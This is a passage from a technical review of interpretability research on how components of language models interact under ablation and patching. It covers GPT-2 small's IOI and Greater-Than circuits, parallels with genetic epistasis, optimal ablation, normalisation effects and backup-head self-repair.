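| Circuit's 26 heads patched | 4.75 | 3.68 |

Patching all 144 heads does less damage than patching only the 26 in the circuit, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is running, and patching them causes a loss of 1.44. Once the circuit is patched, they push the model towards the wrong name, so patching them as well recovers 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Someone who ablated only the circuit would conclude that its heads contribute 4.75, which is more than the loss from patching every head, but part of that damage comes from the other 118 heads running without the circuit.

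A positive interaction between two components indicates a backup only if both help the task. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive interaction, but the negative name movers harm the task, using information from the S-inhibition heads. With 8.6 ablated, the loss from ablating 10.7 rises from −1.25 to −0.62. The interaction is therefore +0.63 because 10.7 does about half as much harm. Reports of an interaction should include the two single effects.

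Measuring interactions changed the account of GPT-2 small's circuit for the Greater-Than task. The original study of the task described the model's early MLPs largely as a chain, in which later ones rely on earlier ones. A pure chain should have only negative interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions between MLP 0 and each of the next three MLPs, but positive ones between MLP 2 and both MLP 1 (+0.22) and MLP 3 (+0.13). Ablating MLP 1 alone reduced performance by 0.37 and ablating MLP 2 alone reduced it by 0.52, but ablating both reduced it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum. MLP 2 therefore seems partly redundant with its neighbours. The pattern held with both mean and resample ablation.

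No one has shown that such readings work as well in neural networks as interaction profiles do in yeast. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpreted most of their results using roles that Wang and colleagues had already established. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also warn that in a model whose functions are spread across many components, an interaction may mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

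### The number of combinations

Measuring how each head interacts with the rest of the model takes little compute. For GPT-2 small, it takes 144 noising runs, 144 denoising runs and two unpatched runs per pair of prompts. Measuring all 10,296 pairs of heads takes about 10 million more runs for 1,000 prompts. Costanzo and colleagues had more than twice that many double mutants, and a run of a small model takes a fraction of a second.

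The number of combinations to measure grows quickly with more components or larger groups. The 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B form 523,776 pairs, and the 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small form about 679 million. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 487,344 groups of three and about 17 million groups of four. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that such a search is infeasible for current models. Methods such as ProxySPEX can estimate interactions from a sample of combinations if only a few interactions matter.

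Geneticists face the same problem with groups of three genes. Yeast's 6,000 genes form about 36 billion such groups. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* covers 195,666 triple mutants, of which 3,196 grew worse than expected from the single and double mutants. Three-gene interactions tend to be weaker than two-gene ones, but yeast probably has about 100 times as many.

Interactions among three or more components are also more sensitive to the choice of formula than pairwise interactions are. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (Chitra, Arnold and Raphael, 2025) compares two formulas that both assume the effects of independent mutations multiply. One divides the observed growth by the predicted growth, and the other subtracts the predicted growth from the observed growth. They always agree on the sign of an interaction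 between two genes, but can disagree when there are three. Suppose each single mutant grows at 0.8 of the normal rate and each double mutant at 0.4. The subtraction formula predicts a rate of −0.064 for the triple mutant, which is impossible, so a triple mutant that grows at 0.1 has a positive interaction. The ratio formula predicts 0.125, so the same mutant has a negative interaction. Switching from subtraction to ratios changed the sign of 12% of 7,957 published three-gene interactions in yeast.

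For larger genomes, geneticists save effort by testing a chosen set of genes against the rest. In *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*, Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) tested 222 genes against about 17,300 others in a human cell line. They disrupted about 4 million pairs of genes, rather than the roughly 150 million needed to test every pair, and found about 89,000 interactions.

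An interpretability researcher could do the same by pairing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit with every head in the model. That would take 3,393 pairs, about a third of all possible pairs. It would miss any redundant pair with both heads outside the circuit, but a denoising sweep could find candidates for those pairs, because each head would restore some of the behaviour by itself.

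## The case that scale and intervention create much of the dependence

A measured interaction can come from the scale on which researchers score the output, or from the value they insert in place of a component, rather than from one component affecting another. To the extent that these choices create the dependence, better choices would make per-component scores more reliable and leave fewer interactions to map.

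### Independence on a chosen scale

Whether two effects count as independent depends on the rule for combining them. Chitra and colleagues note that biologists usually expect the effects of mutations to add for growth rate and to multiply for population size. Suppose each of two mutations slows growth just enough to halve the final population, and together they leave a quarter of it. Their effects on growth rate add exactly. But the losses in population size are 0.5 for each mutation alone and 0.75 for both, so the interaction is −0.25 and the mutations look like links in a chain. Fisher called this distortion "metrical bias" and supposed that transforming the measurements could often remove it, according to *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics* (Carlson, Andrews and Simons, 2025).

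Scoring a language model by probability has the same effect. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, with a logit difference of 4 in favour of the right one. Two components each contribute 2 to that difference, and neither affects the other. If x is the logit difference, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

| | Logit difference | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
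| Both on | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| One off | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Both off | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Loss from removing one | 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Loss from removing both | 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Interaction | 0 | +0.28 | +0.46 |

In probability, the components look like backups, because the first removal costs 0.10 and the second costs another 0.38. If the rest of the model favours the right answer less, so that the logit difference starts at 0, the same removals reduce the probability from 0.50 to 0.12 and then to 0.02. The interaction is now −0.28, and the components look like links in a chain. Log probability, on which perplexity is based, gives an interaction of +0.46 from either starting point. Because log probability is concave in the logit difference, two components that each simply add to the right answer's logit will always look redundant on this measure.

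Anyone who reports interactions in probability or perplexity should therefore check whether they persist in logits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions on the IOI task in logit difference, so the redundancy they found between backup head 10.2 and the name movers, for example, cannot come from the conversion to probability.

### Global epistasis

Geneticists use the term global epistasis for dependence that comes from a single curve applied to a sum of separate effects. Each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden trait, and the curve g turns the hidden trait into the measured one:

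hidden trait = constant + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

measured trait = g(hidden trait)

Here x is 1 if the mutation is present and 0 if it is absent, and β is its effect. The curve is usually monotone, meaning it never changes direction. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* illustrates this with two exponential curves, one that keeps getting steeper and one that levels off. A helpful mutation has a larger effect in an organism that is already doing well if the curve steepens, and a smaller effect if it levels off. Either curve makes almost every pair of mutations appear to interact, although the model has no pairwise terms.

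Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin (2018), in *Inferring the shape of global epistasis*, fitted flexible monotone curves to data on three proteins and found strong curvature in all three. In some, the curve and the separate effects of mutations accounted for nearly all the variation, while in others substantial interactions between specific mutations remained.

*The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) reports a larger test, a reanalysis of 20 sets of measurements on antibodies, enzymes and other proteins. It used an S-shaped curve with only two free numbers, the lowest and highest values the trait can take, and predicted variants left out of the fit. The table gives the median R² across the 20 sets.

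| Terms in the model | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Separate effects and pairs | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Separate effects, pairs and triples | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With pairwise effects and the curve included, R² was at least 0.92 in every set. The curve helped most where many variants lay at the limits of the measurable range. In the most extreme case, 99.9% of 65,536 variants of an antibody bound an influenza B protein too weakly to detect. Adding the curve raised the share of variance explained by separate effects from 1% to 97%. In another antibody set, where almost every variant fell within the range, the curve made little difference.

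The choice of reference still mattered. When Park and colleagues used the same kind of curve but measured every effect from the wild type, the median R² for variants with more mutations was below 0.2. The low R² comes partly from measurement noise, which accumulates in terms defined relative to a single reference.

### What a fitted curve can hide

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, objected to a preprint of this work. They argue that a large group of variants with no detectable binding, as in the influenza B data, may be evidence of strong interactions. Binding may require several contacts at once, so that several mutations do nothing separately but produce binding together. A model with a curve would instead give each mutation its own effect on binding, too weak to measure, and would leave out the cooperation.

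The two toy pairs of components show why a good fit cannot tell us whether behaviour comes from a threshold on a sum or from two parts that physically depend on each other. Let a and b each be 1 when their component is on and 0 when it is off. The redundant pair works whenever a + b is above 0.5, and the dependent pair works whenever a + b is above 1.5. Both can be written as a sum of separate effects followed by a sharp threshold, so a steep enough S-curve fits either one almost perfectly, whichever mechanism produces the behaviour.

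One way to look for a curved scale is to plot the measured traits against the values predicted from separate effects. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* reports that a curved scale bends the whole cloud of points in such a plot, while many unrelated interactions scatter them. But Dupic and colleagues simulated 12 mutations with four specific pairwise interactions and no curved scale, and the plot still bent. Reddy and Desai similarly argue in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* that widespread small-scale interactions can produce consistent overall trends in evolution experiments.

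Park and colleagues reply in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (2024) that their method does not absorb real interactions under realistic conditions. In one simulation, they took specific interactions from a real data set and added no curve. The fitted curve's limits fell well outside the data, so the curve had no effect. In another, they generated traits from three-way interactions alone and passed them through an S-curve. Models restricted to single effects and pairs explained none of the variance, as they should.

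The disagreement depends partly on which interactions are realistic. Dupic and colleagues placed all four of their interactions among the same four mutations and made each about five times as large as a typical single effect. A few strong interactions that share mutations are easier to mistake for a curve. This case is relevant to neural networks, where a few attention heads may account for most of the network's performance on a task.

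Dupic and colleagues recommend measuring the instrument's nonlinearity directly where possible, instead of fitting a curve. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they know exactly how the model converts logits to probabilities and can undo that step, but they do not know in advance what nonlinearities the earlier layers introduce.

### Changes of sign

No monotone rescaling can remove a change in the sign of a component's effect between backgrounds, which geneticists call sign epistasis. If adding the component raises the score in one background and lowers it in another, an increasing rescaling preserves both directions and a decreasing one reverses both, so the two effects still have opposite signs.

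The PDZ mutation T-2F changes sign in this way, and so does Y197R in the fluorescent proteins. Poelwijk and colleagues fitted and reduced the overall curvature in the fluorescence data before they calculated any epistasis. In a neural network, name mover 9.6 also changes sign, since on average it helps the IOI task in the corrupted run and harms it in the clean one.

A single pair of components gives little evidence about whether scale creates their dependence, unless an effect changes sign. If removing each component strictly lowers the score whether or not the other is present, some increasing rescaling of the score will always make the two effects add, however large their interaction. A perfectly redundant pair does not meet this condition, because removing one component while the other is present leaves the score unchanged. The evidence is stronger when one rescaling has to account for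 many combinations at once.

Carlson and colleagues test for specific interactions between mutations by comparing rankings. They rank mutations by the measured trait of each single mutant, then rank them again in variants that also carry another mutation, i. If the only source of dependence is a monotone curve linking a hidden trait to the measured one, the two rankings should match. A mutation that moves far up or down the ranking probably interacts with i specifically. On three protein data sets, the test identified known physical contacts about as accurately as more complicated methods, without assuming a particular shape for the curve. However, it assumes a single hidden trait, and it has little power where most variants have the minimum trait value, because noise then determines their order.

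The same reasoning suggests that a single curve cannot explain how heads interact on the IOI task. If each head added a fixed amount to a hidden total, noising and denoising would rank the heads identically. But when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, the two rankings differ widely, and S-inhibition head 8.6 comes first in one and near the bottom of the other. Averaging over 1,000 prompts could reorder heads with similar effects, but is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. Heads that act through later heads do not fit a model in which every part adds directly to one sum.

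### Deletion and spoofing

Ablating a component removes information and also passes a replacement value to later components. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates the two effects. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the current prompt. *Spoofing* is the damage caused by false information in the replacement value. That value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the outputs of other components and put later layers in a state that never arose in training.

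Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information, because none of the replacement values depends on the current prompt. They differ in how much misleading information they add. Zeros and averages may be values that the component never produces. A resampled value is realistic, but it comes from another prompt, so a name mover head might insert a name that doesn't appear in the current one. How much the replacement disturbs the network may also affect how much other components appear to compensate.

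Li and Janson propose the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, intact model)

L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones, and it is averaged over the task's prompts. To find the optimal constant, the researcher starts from the component's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from the constants it might insert, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond the optimal constant's to spoofing.

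The comparison covered the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The reference rankings came from patching from a matched prompt with different names, which keeps most of the context consistent.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
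| Resample | 18% | 0.83 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation was avoidable. The rankings differ less than the sizes of the measured effects, so much of a conventional ranking still holds, especially with mean or resample ablation. These losses are divergences between probability distributions, so the scale problem affects them too.

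### Circuits found with optimal ablation

Spoofing should be worse in circuit studies because they ablate everything outside the circuit at once. Li and Janson searched for circuits by jointly learning which connections to keep and which constants to insert in place of the others. On IOI, with 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under matched-prompt patching, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resample ablation.

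Optimal ablation also made circuits that researchers had assembled by hand compare better with those found by search. Under the other ablation methods, a search could find IOI circuits with fewer connections than the manual circuit and about 85% less loss, which suggests that the manual circuit is poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss. On the Greater-Than task, the reduction was 70% to 84% under the other methods and 42% under optimal ablation. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing had unfairly penalised the manual circuits.

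Li and Janson also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Earlier work had added random noise to the subject's tokens in a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored parts of the clean run to see which ones recovered the answer. This made many layers look slightly important. When Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead, the effect was concentrated in a few layers. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five layers had recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

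Optimal constants carry no information about the individual prompt, but they can carry information about the task because researchers train them on it. A constant might supply the signal that makes later layers copy a name, for instance, and the component that normally supplies it would then look unnecessary. When researchers train hundreds of constants together, the constants may produce part of the performance credited to the circuit.

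The best constant also depends on which other components are ablated. Every candidate circuit would need new constants, so Li and Janson could not use their method with standard searches that test one connection at a time. Re-optimising both constants for a joint ablation can only lower the joint loss or leave it unchanged, so the measured pairwise interaction is never higher than it would be with the constants chosen separately. Optimal ablation removes some artificial dependence, but its scores still depend on the state of the other components.

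### Normalisation

Some coupling between components remains whatever value the researcher inserts. Before a component reads the residual stream, a normalisation layer rescales it. A common version is

N(r) = γ × r / √(average of r² + ε)

where r is the residual stream, γ is a learned scale for each entry and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator depends on everything in the stream.

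Suppose components A and B write perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, so their sum has length 5. Ignoring γ and a constant factor, normalisation divides by this length, which shrinks the two contributions to 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes A, the sum has length 4, and B's contribution after normalisation rises to 1. B looks 25% stronger although its output has not changed. In a real model with many contributions, removing one head usually changes the length much less.

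Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the resulting interaction between a head and the MLP in the same layer. Let r be the residual stream after the attention heads have written to it, η the part that the ablation removes, and g the normalisation followed by the MLP. Treating the two components as independent leaves out

g(r − η) − g(r)

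which is the change in the MLP's output when the head is ablated. For a small η, this is approximately −η times the slope of g, with an error that shrinks with the square of η. It is zero if the researcher ablates only the MLP, because the head has already run, but generally not if they ablate the head. This dependence is part of how the model computes its answer, so a better replacement value can reduce it but not eliminate it.

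### Patching and weight edits

Khemais's main subject is a disagreement between two kinds of intervention. Patching changes a component's output in one run, while a weight edit changes the model's parameters and so affects every later run. To compare them, Khemais uses a simplified model in which each component i writes in a fixed direction, by an amount αᵢ that depends on the prompt. The score is a weighted sum of these amounts plus a remainder, and the model's decision depends on whether the score is positive or negative. If βᵢ is the weight of component i, then for prompts A and B

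effect on B's score of patching i from A = βᵢ × [αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)]

effect on B's score of removing i = −βᵢ × αᵢ(B)

Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two prompts, while removal measures its whole contribution on one prompt. Either effect can be large when the other is small. For example, a component that contributes 5 on both prompts has a patching effect of zero and a removal effect of −5.

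In the opposite case, two components look redundant even though their effects on the score add exactly and neither responds to the removal of the other. Suppose each contributes 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component from A into B raises B's score to 0.5 and reverses the decision. Removing either one on B raises the score only to −0.5 and leaves the decision unchanged. Each component therefore seems sufficient but not necessary, as one would expect of a component and its backup.

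The difference comes from the replacement value. Khemais also proves that removing the same direction from a single component's weights or from its activations gives identical results throughout the network. So when patching and weight edits disagree, a researcher should first check what each method put in the component's place.

### Conditional collapse

The theory is named for what can happen when a researcher removes the components behind a two-branch rule. For example, two prompts that call for opposite branches might have scores of 3 and −1. If the removed components supplied the whole difference between the prompts, contributing +2 on the first and −2 on the second, both scores become 1, the average of the original two. The model then takes the positive branch on both prompts and always gets the second one wrong.

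The removed components distinguished between the branches rather than carrying out the negative one. Which branch survives their removal depends only on the average score. If the scores had been 1 and −3, the same removal would have left both at −1 and broken the positive branch instead.

Exact collapse requires the removed contributions to be equal and opposite and to contain all of the difference. Khemais also gives an approximate version of these conditions and tests it on small transformers trained on an artificial task. About one in ten prompt pairs met the approximate conditions, but collapse occurred on about four times as many.

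Across 39 ablations of these networks, the additive model's predictions were worse when the interaction it leaves out was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 ablations suggested a clear cutoff in interaction size below which the model could be trusted, but that cutoff did not hold for the other 25. Researchers who want to use the additive formulas therefore still have to measure the interaction in their own network.

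## Do backup components wait until something fails?

When researchers remove the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, other heads compensate for most of the lost contribution. If those heads were idle beforehand, researchers could not have found them with any score measured in the intact model. If they were already active, researchers might be able to predict their response without removing anything.

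McGrath and colleagues describe both possibilities with a toy circuit. One component outputs x, which normally equals some value u, and everything downstream adds a response f, so the final output is y = x + f. Two kinds of response keep y constant when a researcher sets x to zero:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

In erasure, the downstream components always cancel x, and removing x also removes the cancellation. If they are self-repairing instead, they do nothing until x departs from its normal value, and then they supply what is missing. A researcher could therefore observe only erasure in the intact model.

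### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

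Later layers compensated for the ablated one. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, which they called erasure, and that this erasure weakened after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect. At layer 23, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the response came from MLPs.

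Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned its backup components because of dropout, but this Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda published a broader study of self-repair in 2024, using replacement values drawn from general text. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), the study traced the repair partly to normalisation and partly to a few late neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. The study concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Two studies from 2026 look for more regular patterns in self-repair, starting from opposite assumptions about what backups do in the intact model.

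### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues assume that a backup may be dormant, so they look for it after a failure. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a known set of primary components, here the three name movers. They ablate every other head twice, once with the primary set running and once with it removed:

score = size of the head's effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect with the primary set running

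The size of an effect here is the variance, across the whole vocabulary, of how much the ablation changes each token's logit. Each token is weighted by its probability in the intact model. This measure ignores any amount added equally to all logits and does not require knowing the right answer.

They also prove that intact-state scores can fail completely. Let q be 1 when the primary set is running and 0 when it is not, and let b be the activity of a backup, normally 1. Suppose the output is

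logits = base + w × [q + (1 − q) × b]

When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 for any b, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient of the output with respect to b is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant component that has an activity of 1 but does not appear in the formula. Any score calculated from a component's own activity, gradient and single-ablation effect therefore gives both components the same value. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating the backup removes all of w, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

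The proof applies only to scores that measure one component at a time in the intact model. It does not cover methods that compare a component with the name movers. It also does not cover denoising, because the name movers carry no useful signal in the corrupted run.

A second proof shows that the change in a head's effect when the primary set is removed equals the sum of all the interactions between that head and members of the set. With three name movers in the set, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three groups of three and one group of four, each including the head being tested. The method measures this total with two ablations per head, but it doesn't separate the terms, and terms with opposite signs may cancel. Not counting the unmodified run, it takes 283 runs per prompt for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, while measuring only the pairwise interactions takes 567.

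The score compares the sizes of effects and ignores their signs. If a head's effect changed from −1 to +1 for every token, its score would be zero.

### Finding the published backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether various rankings put the eight published IOI backups above the other 133 candidates. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup (0.5 for random guessing).

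| Basis of the ranking | State of the name movers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Running | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate (AtP*) | Running | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removal | Removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Output strength that varies with the name movers' | Running | 0.93 |
| Attention from the last token to the right name | Running | 0.96 |

Conditional co-ablation does much better than the standard intact-state scores, though its top eight heads include only four of the published backups and its top 20 include six. The last two rows show that the intact model contains enough information to find most backups, but using that information requires knowing which heads are the name movers or what they attend to.

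The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage that does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 groups that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. With these groups as the primary set, the AUC averaged 0.40.

The main test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their effects after removing the name movers, which is half of what conditional co-ablation measures. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five heads, using only attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. Three of the five are published backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation scored 0.444, so the advantage does not depend on how Wang and colleagues chose their heads.

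Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads take part in the repair by removing the name movers and freezing other heads at their outputs from the intact run, so they could not respond. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the published backups. But freezing the top eight from AtP*, none of which is a published backup, lowered it by 1.36, so a large loss does not show that the frozen heads are backups.

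The evidence from other behaviours and models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the score correlated positively with the loss from freezing each head in 11 of 12 tests, which covered four kinds of primary head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, of up to 8 billion parameters, on continuing repeated random sequences. They removed the four main induction heads together with ten heads chosen by each method. The average damage was 6.7 times that from choosing ten heads at random when they used conditional co-ablation, and 6.9 times when they used AtP*, which does not require removing anything first. A method can also do well on this test by choosing heads that already mattered before the removal, so the test is weak evidence about which method finds backups. Conditional co-ablation's large advantage on the IOI task has therefore not been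 shown elsewhere.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already responding to it in the intact model. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each statement was paired with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict.

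They express any change to a core neuron as a dose. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activity on a statement and on its partner, and Δ the partner's value minus the statement's own. Setting the activity to v gives

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

The intact model has a dose of +1. A dose of 0 removes the information about whether the statement is true, and a dose of −1 inverts it. For example, suppose a neuron has an activity of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 3 gives a dose of 0 on both. Zero ablation, which sets the neuron to 0, has opposite effects on the two statements. It gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a full inversion, and +1.5 on the false one, which strengthens the normal signal.

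At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of other neurons, and of fixed directions in the outputs of heads and MLPs. They replaced each one's activity with its activity on the partner prompt, at the same dose, and recorded how much the preference for the right verdict fell. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here *own* is what the neuron or direction contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A negative γ makes it a *counterweight*, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A positive γ makes it a *relay*, which passes the signal on.

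One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B, with an *own* value of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73. The line gives a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 with the core's signal removed and +0.40 with it inverted. The neuron pushes against the right answer in the intact model, and removing the core's signal only weakens that push. Researchers doing an ablation study would see a rise of 0.73 and might call it repair.

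Of the 81 neurons and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected only neurons and directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

The lines, fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, predicted the contributions measured at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of the range over which a contribution varied. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, so the true response is slightly curved. The response levels off beyond full inversion, and the law no longer applies there.

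The model's weights partly predict the response. The more closely the direction a core neuron writes matches the directions another component reads, the steeper the slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match predicts the order of the slopes by size but not their exact values or signs, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

Ahmad and colleagues limit their main claim to one task and a single answer token, and they leave open whether the law applies to longer generated text. To check the law outside that task, they tested it on the IOI circuit. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and moved their outputs towards those from a prompt with the two names swapped. Seven of the ten later-layer heads they examined followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slopes were −0.89 for negative name mover 10.7 and −0.13 for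 backup head 11.2.

The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response because it received the core's signal mainly through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight.

### Which IOI backups respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the eight published backups directly. They patched each one with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, first with the name movers intact and then with the name movers patched too. The table lists the resulting losses in logit difference next to the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues.

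| Backup | Loss, name movers running | Loss, name movers patched | Change | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 | Not reachable |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 | Not reachable |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 | Near zero |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 | Near zero |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 | −0.018 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 | −0.127 |
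| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 | −0.018 |

Of the four backups that behave most like name movers (heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10), three barely change. Two other heads, 10.2 and 11.2, account for about four fifths of the total change. Head 11.2 is already active in the intact model, where it harms the task, and it helps once the name movers are removed. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 also have the steepest slopes of any published backup, although the two studies used different replacement values and Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 intact.

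The architecture explains part of this pattern, because heads 9.0 and 9.7 run in the same layer as two of the name movers and before the third. Removing the name movers therefore cannot change the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7. These two heads could still qualify as backups because Wang and colleagues selected heads whose effect was above a threshold after the removal, whether or not it had grown.

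Denoising does not identify the heads that respond most, because doing the same job as a name mover is a different property from doing more of that job when the name movers are missing. It ranks the four backups that resemble name movers between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads, but puts head 11.2 in 142nd place.

Patching the name movers changes the effect of head 10.7 more than that of any backup. The head harms the task by 1.25 when the name movers are running but helps by 0.27 when they are patched. This change of 1.52 is larger than the changes in all eight backups combined (1.06), although effects measured one head at a time need not add up when several heads respond together.

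Gong and colleagues' measurements of direct contributions also show that the backups are not alone in compensating:

| Group of heads | Direct contribution, intact | Direct contribution, name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight published backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups already contribute before anything fails, at about a third of their later level. After the failure, they gain 1.11 and the other heads gain 1.17, so about half of the compensation comes from heads outside the published list.

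### Repair in larger and compressed models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these kinds of compensation and measured them on the IOI task in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, as name movers do. They also identified copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model already favours, as 10.7 does. The loss in logit difference is then

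loss = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

The removed contribution is what the ablated heads added directly in the intact model. Released suppression is how much the copy-suppression heads' opposition decreases. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and the last term is the effect of the final rescaling.

Released suppression and backup responses occur together. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of that, the backup response for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the rest.

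Larger Pythia models repaired less. After a contribution of 0.5 logits was removed, the smallest model ended 0.05 above its original logit difference, while the largest ended 0.38 below it. This is partly because the largest model had less suppression to release. In the intact models, copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 25% of its final value at 410 million parameters, but only 5% at 12 billion.

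Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of the smaller models favour the right name too strongly and that suppression later corrects this. Measurements during training are consistent with that explanation, but the researchers did not test it by intervening in training.

The net response of the other attention heads was also smaller in larger models. After an ablation that removed about 0.8 logits, this response offset about 80% of the drop that remained after released suppression in the smallest model, and 9% in the largest. The largest model still had useful backups. Freezing its main responding heads increased the loss by 0.30, even though the net response of all such heads was only 0.07. The model with 1 billion parameters had one main responding head, and the model with 12 billion had 34. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes among many heads may partly cancel,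 but they have not tested this.

Self-repair matters in practice because compression damages components in models that people then deploy. Quantisation, one form of compression, stores weights with fewer bits. When Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately poor method to quantise ten retrieval heads in the smallest model to 4 bits, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With a better method, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between.

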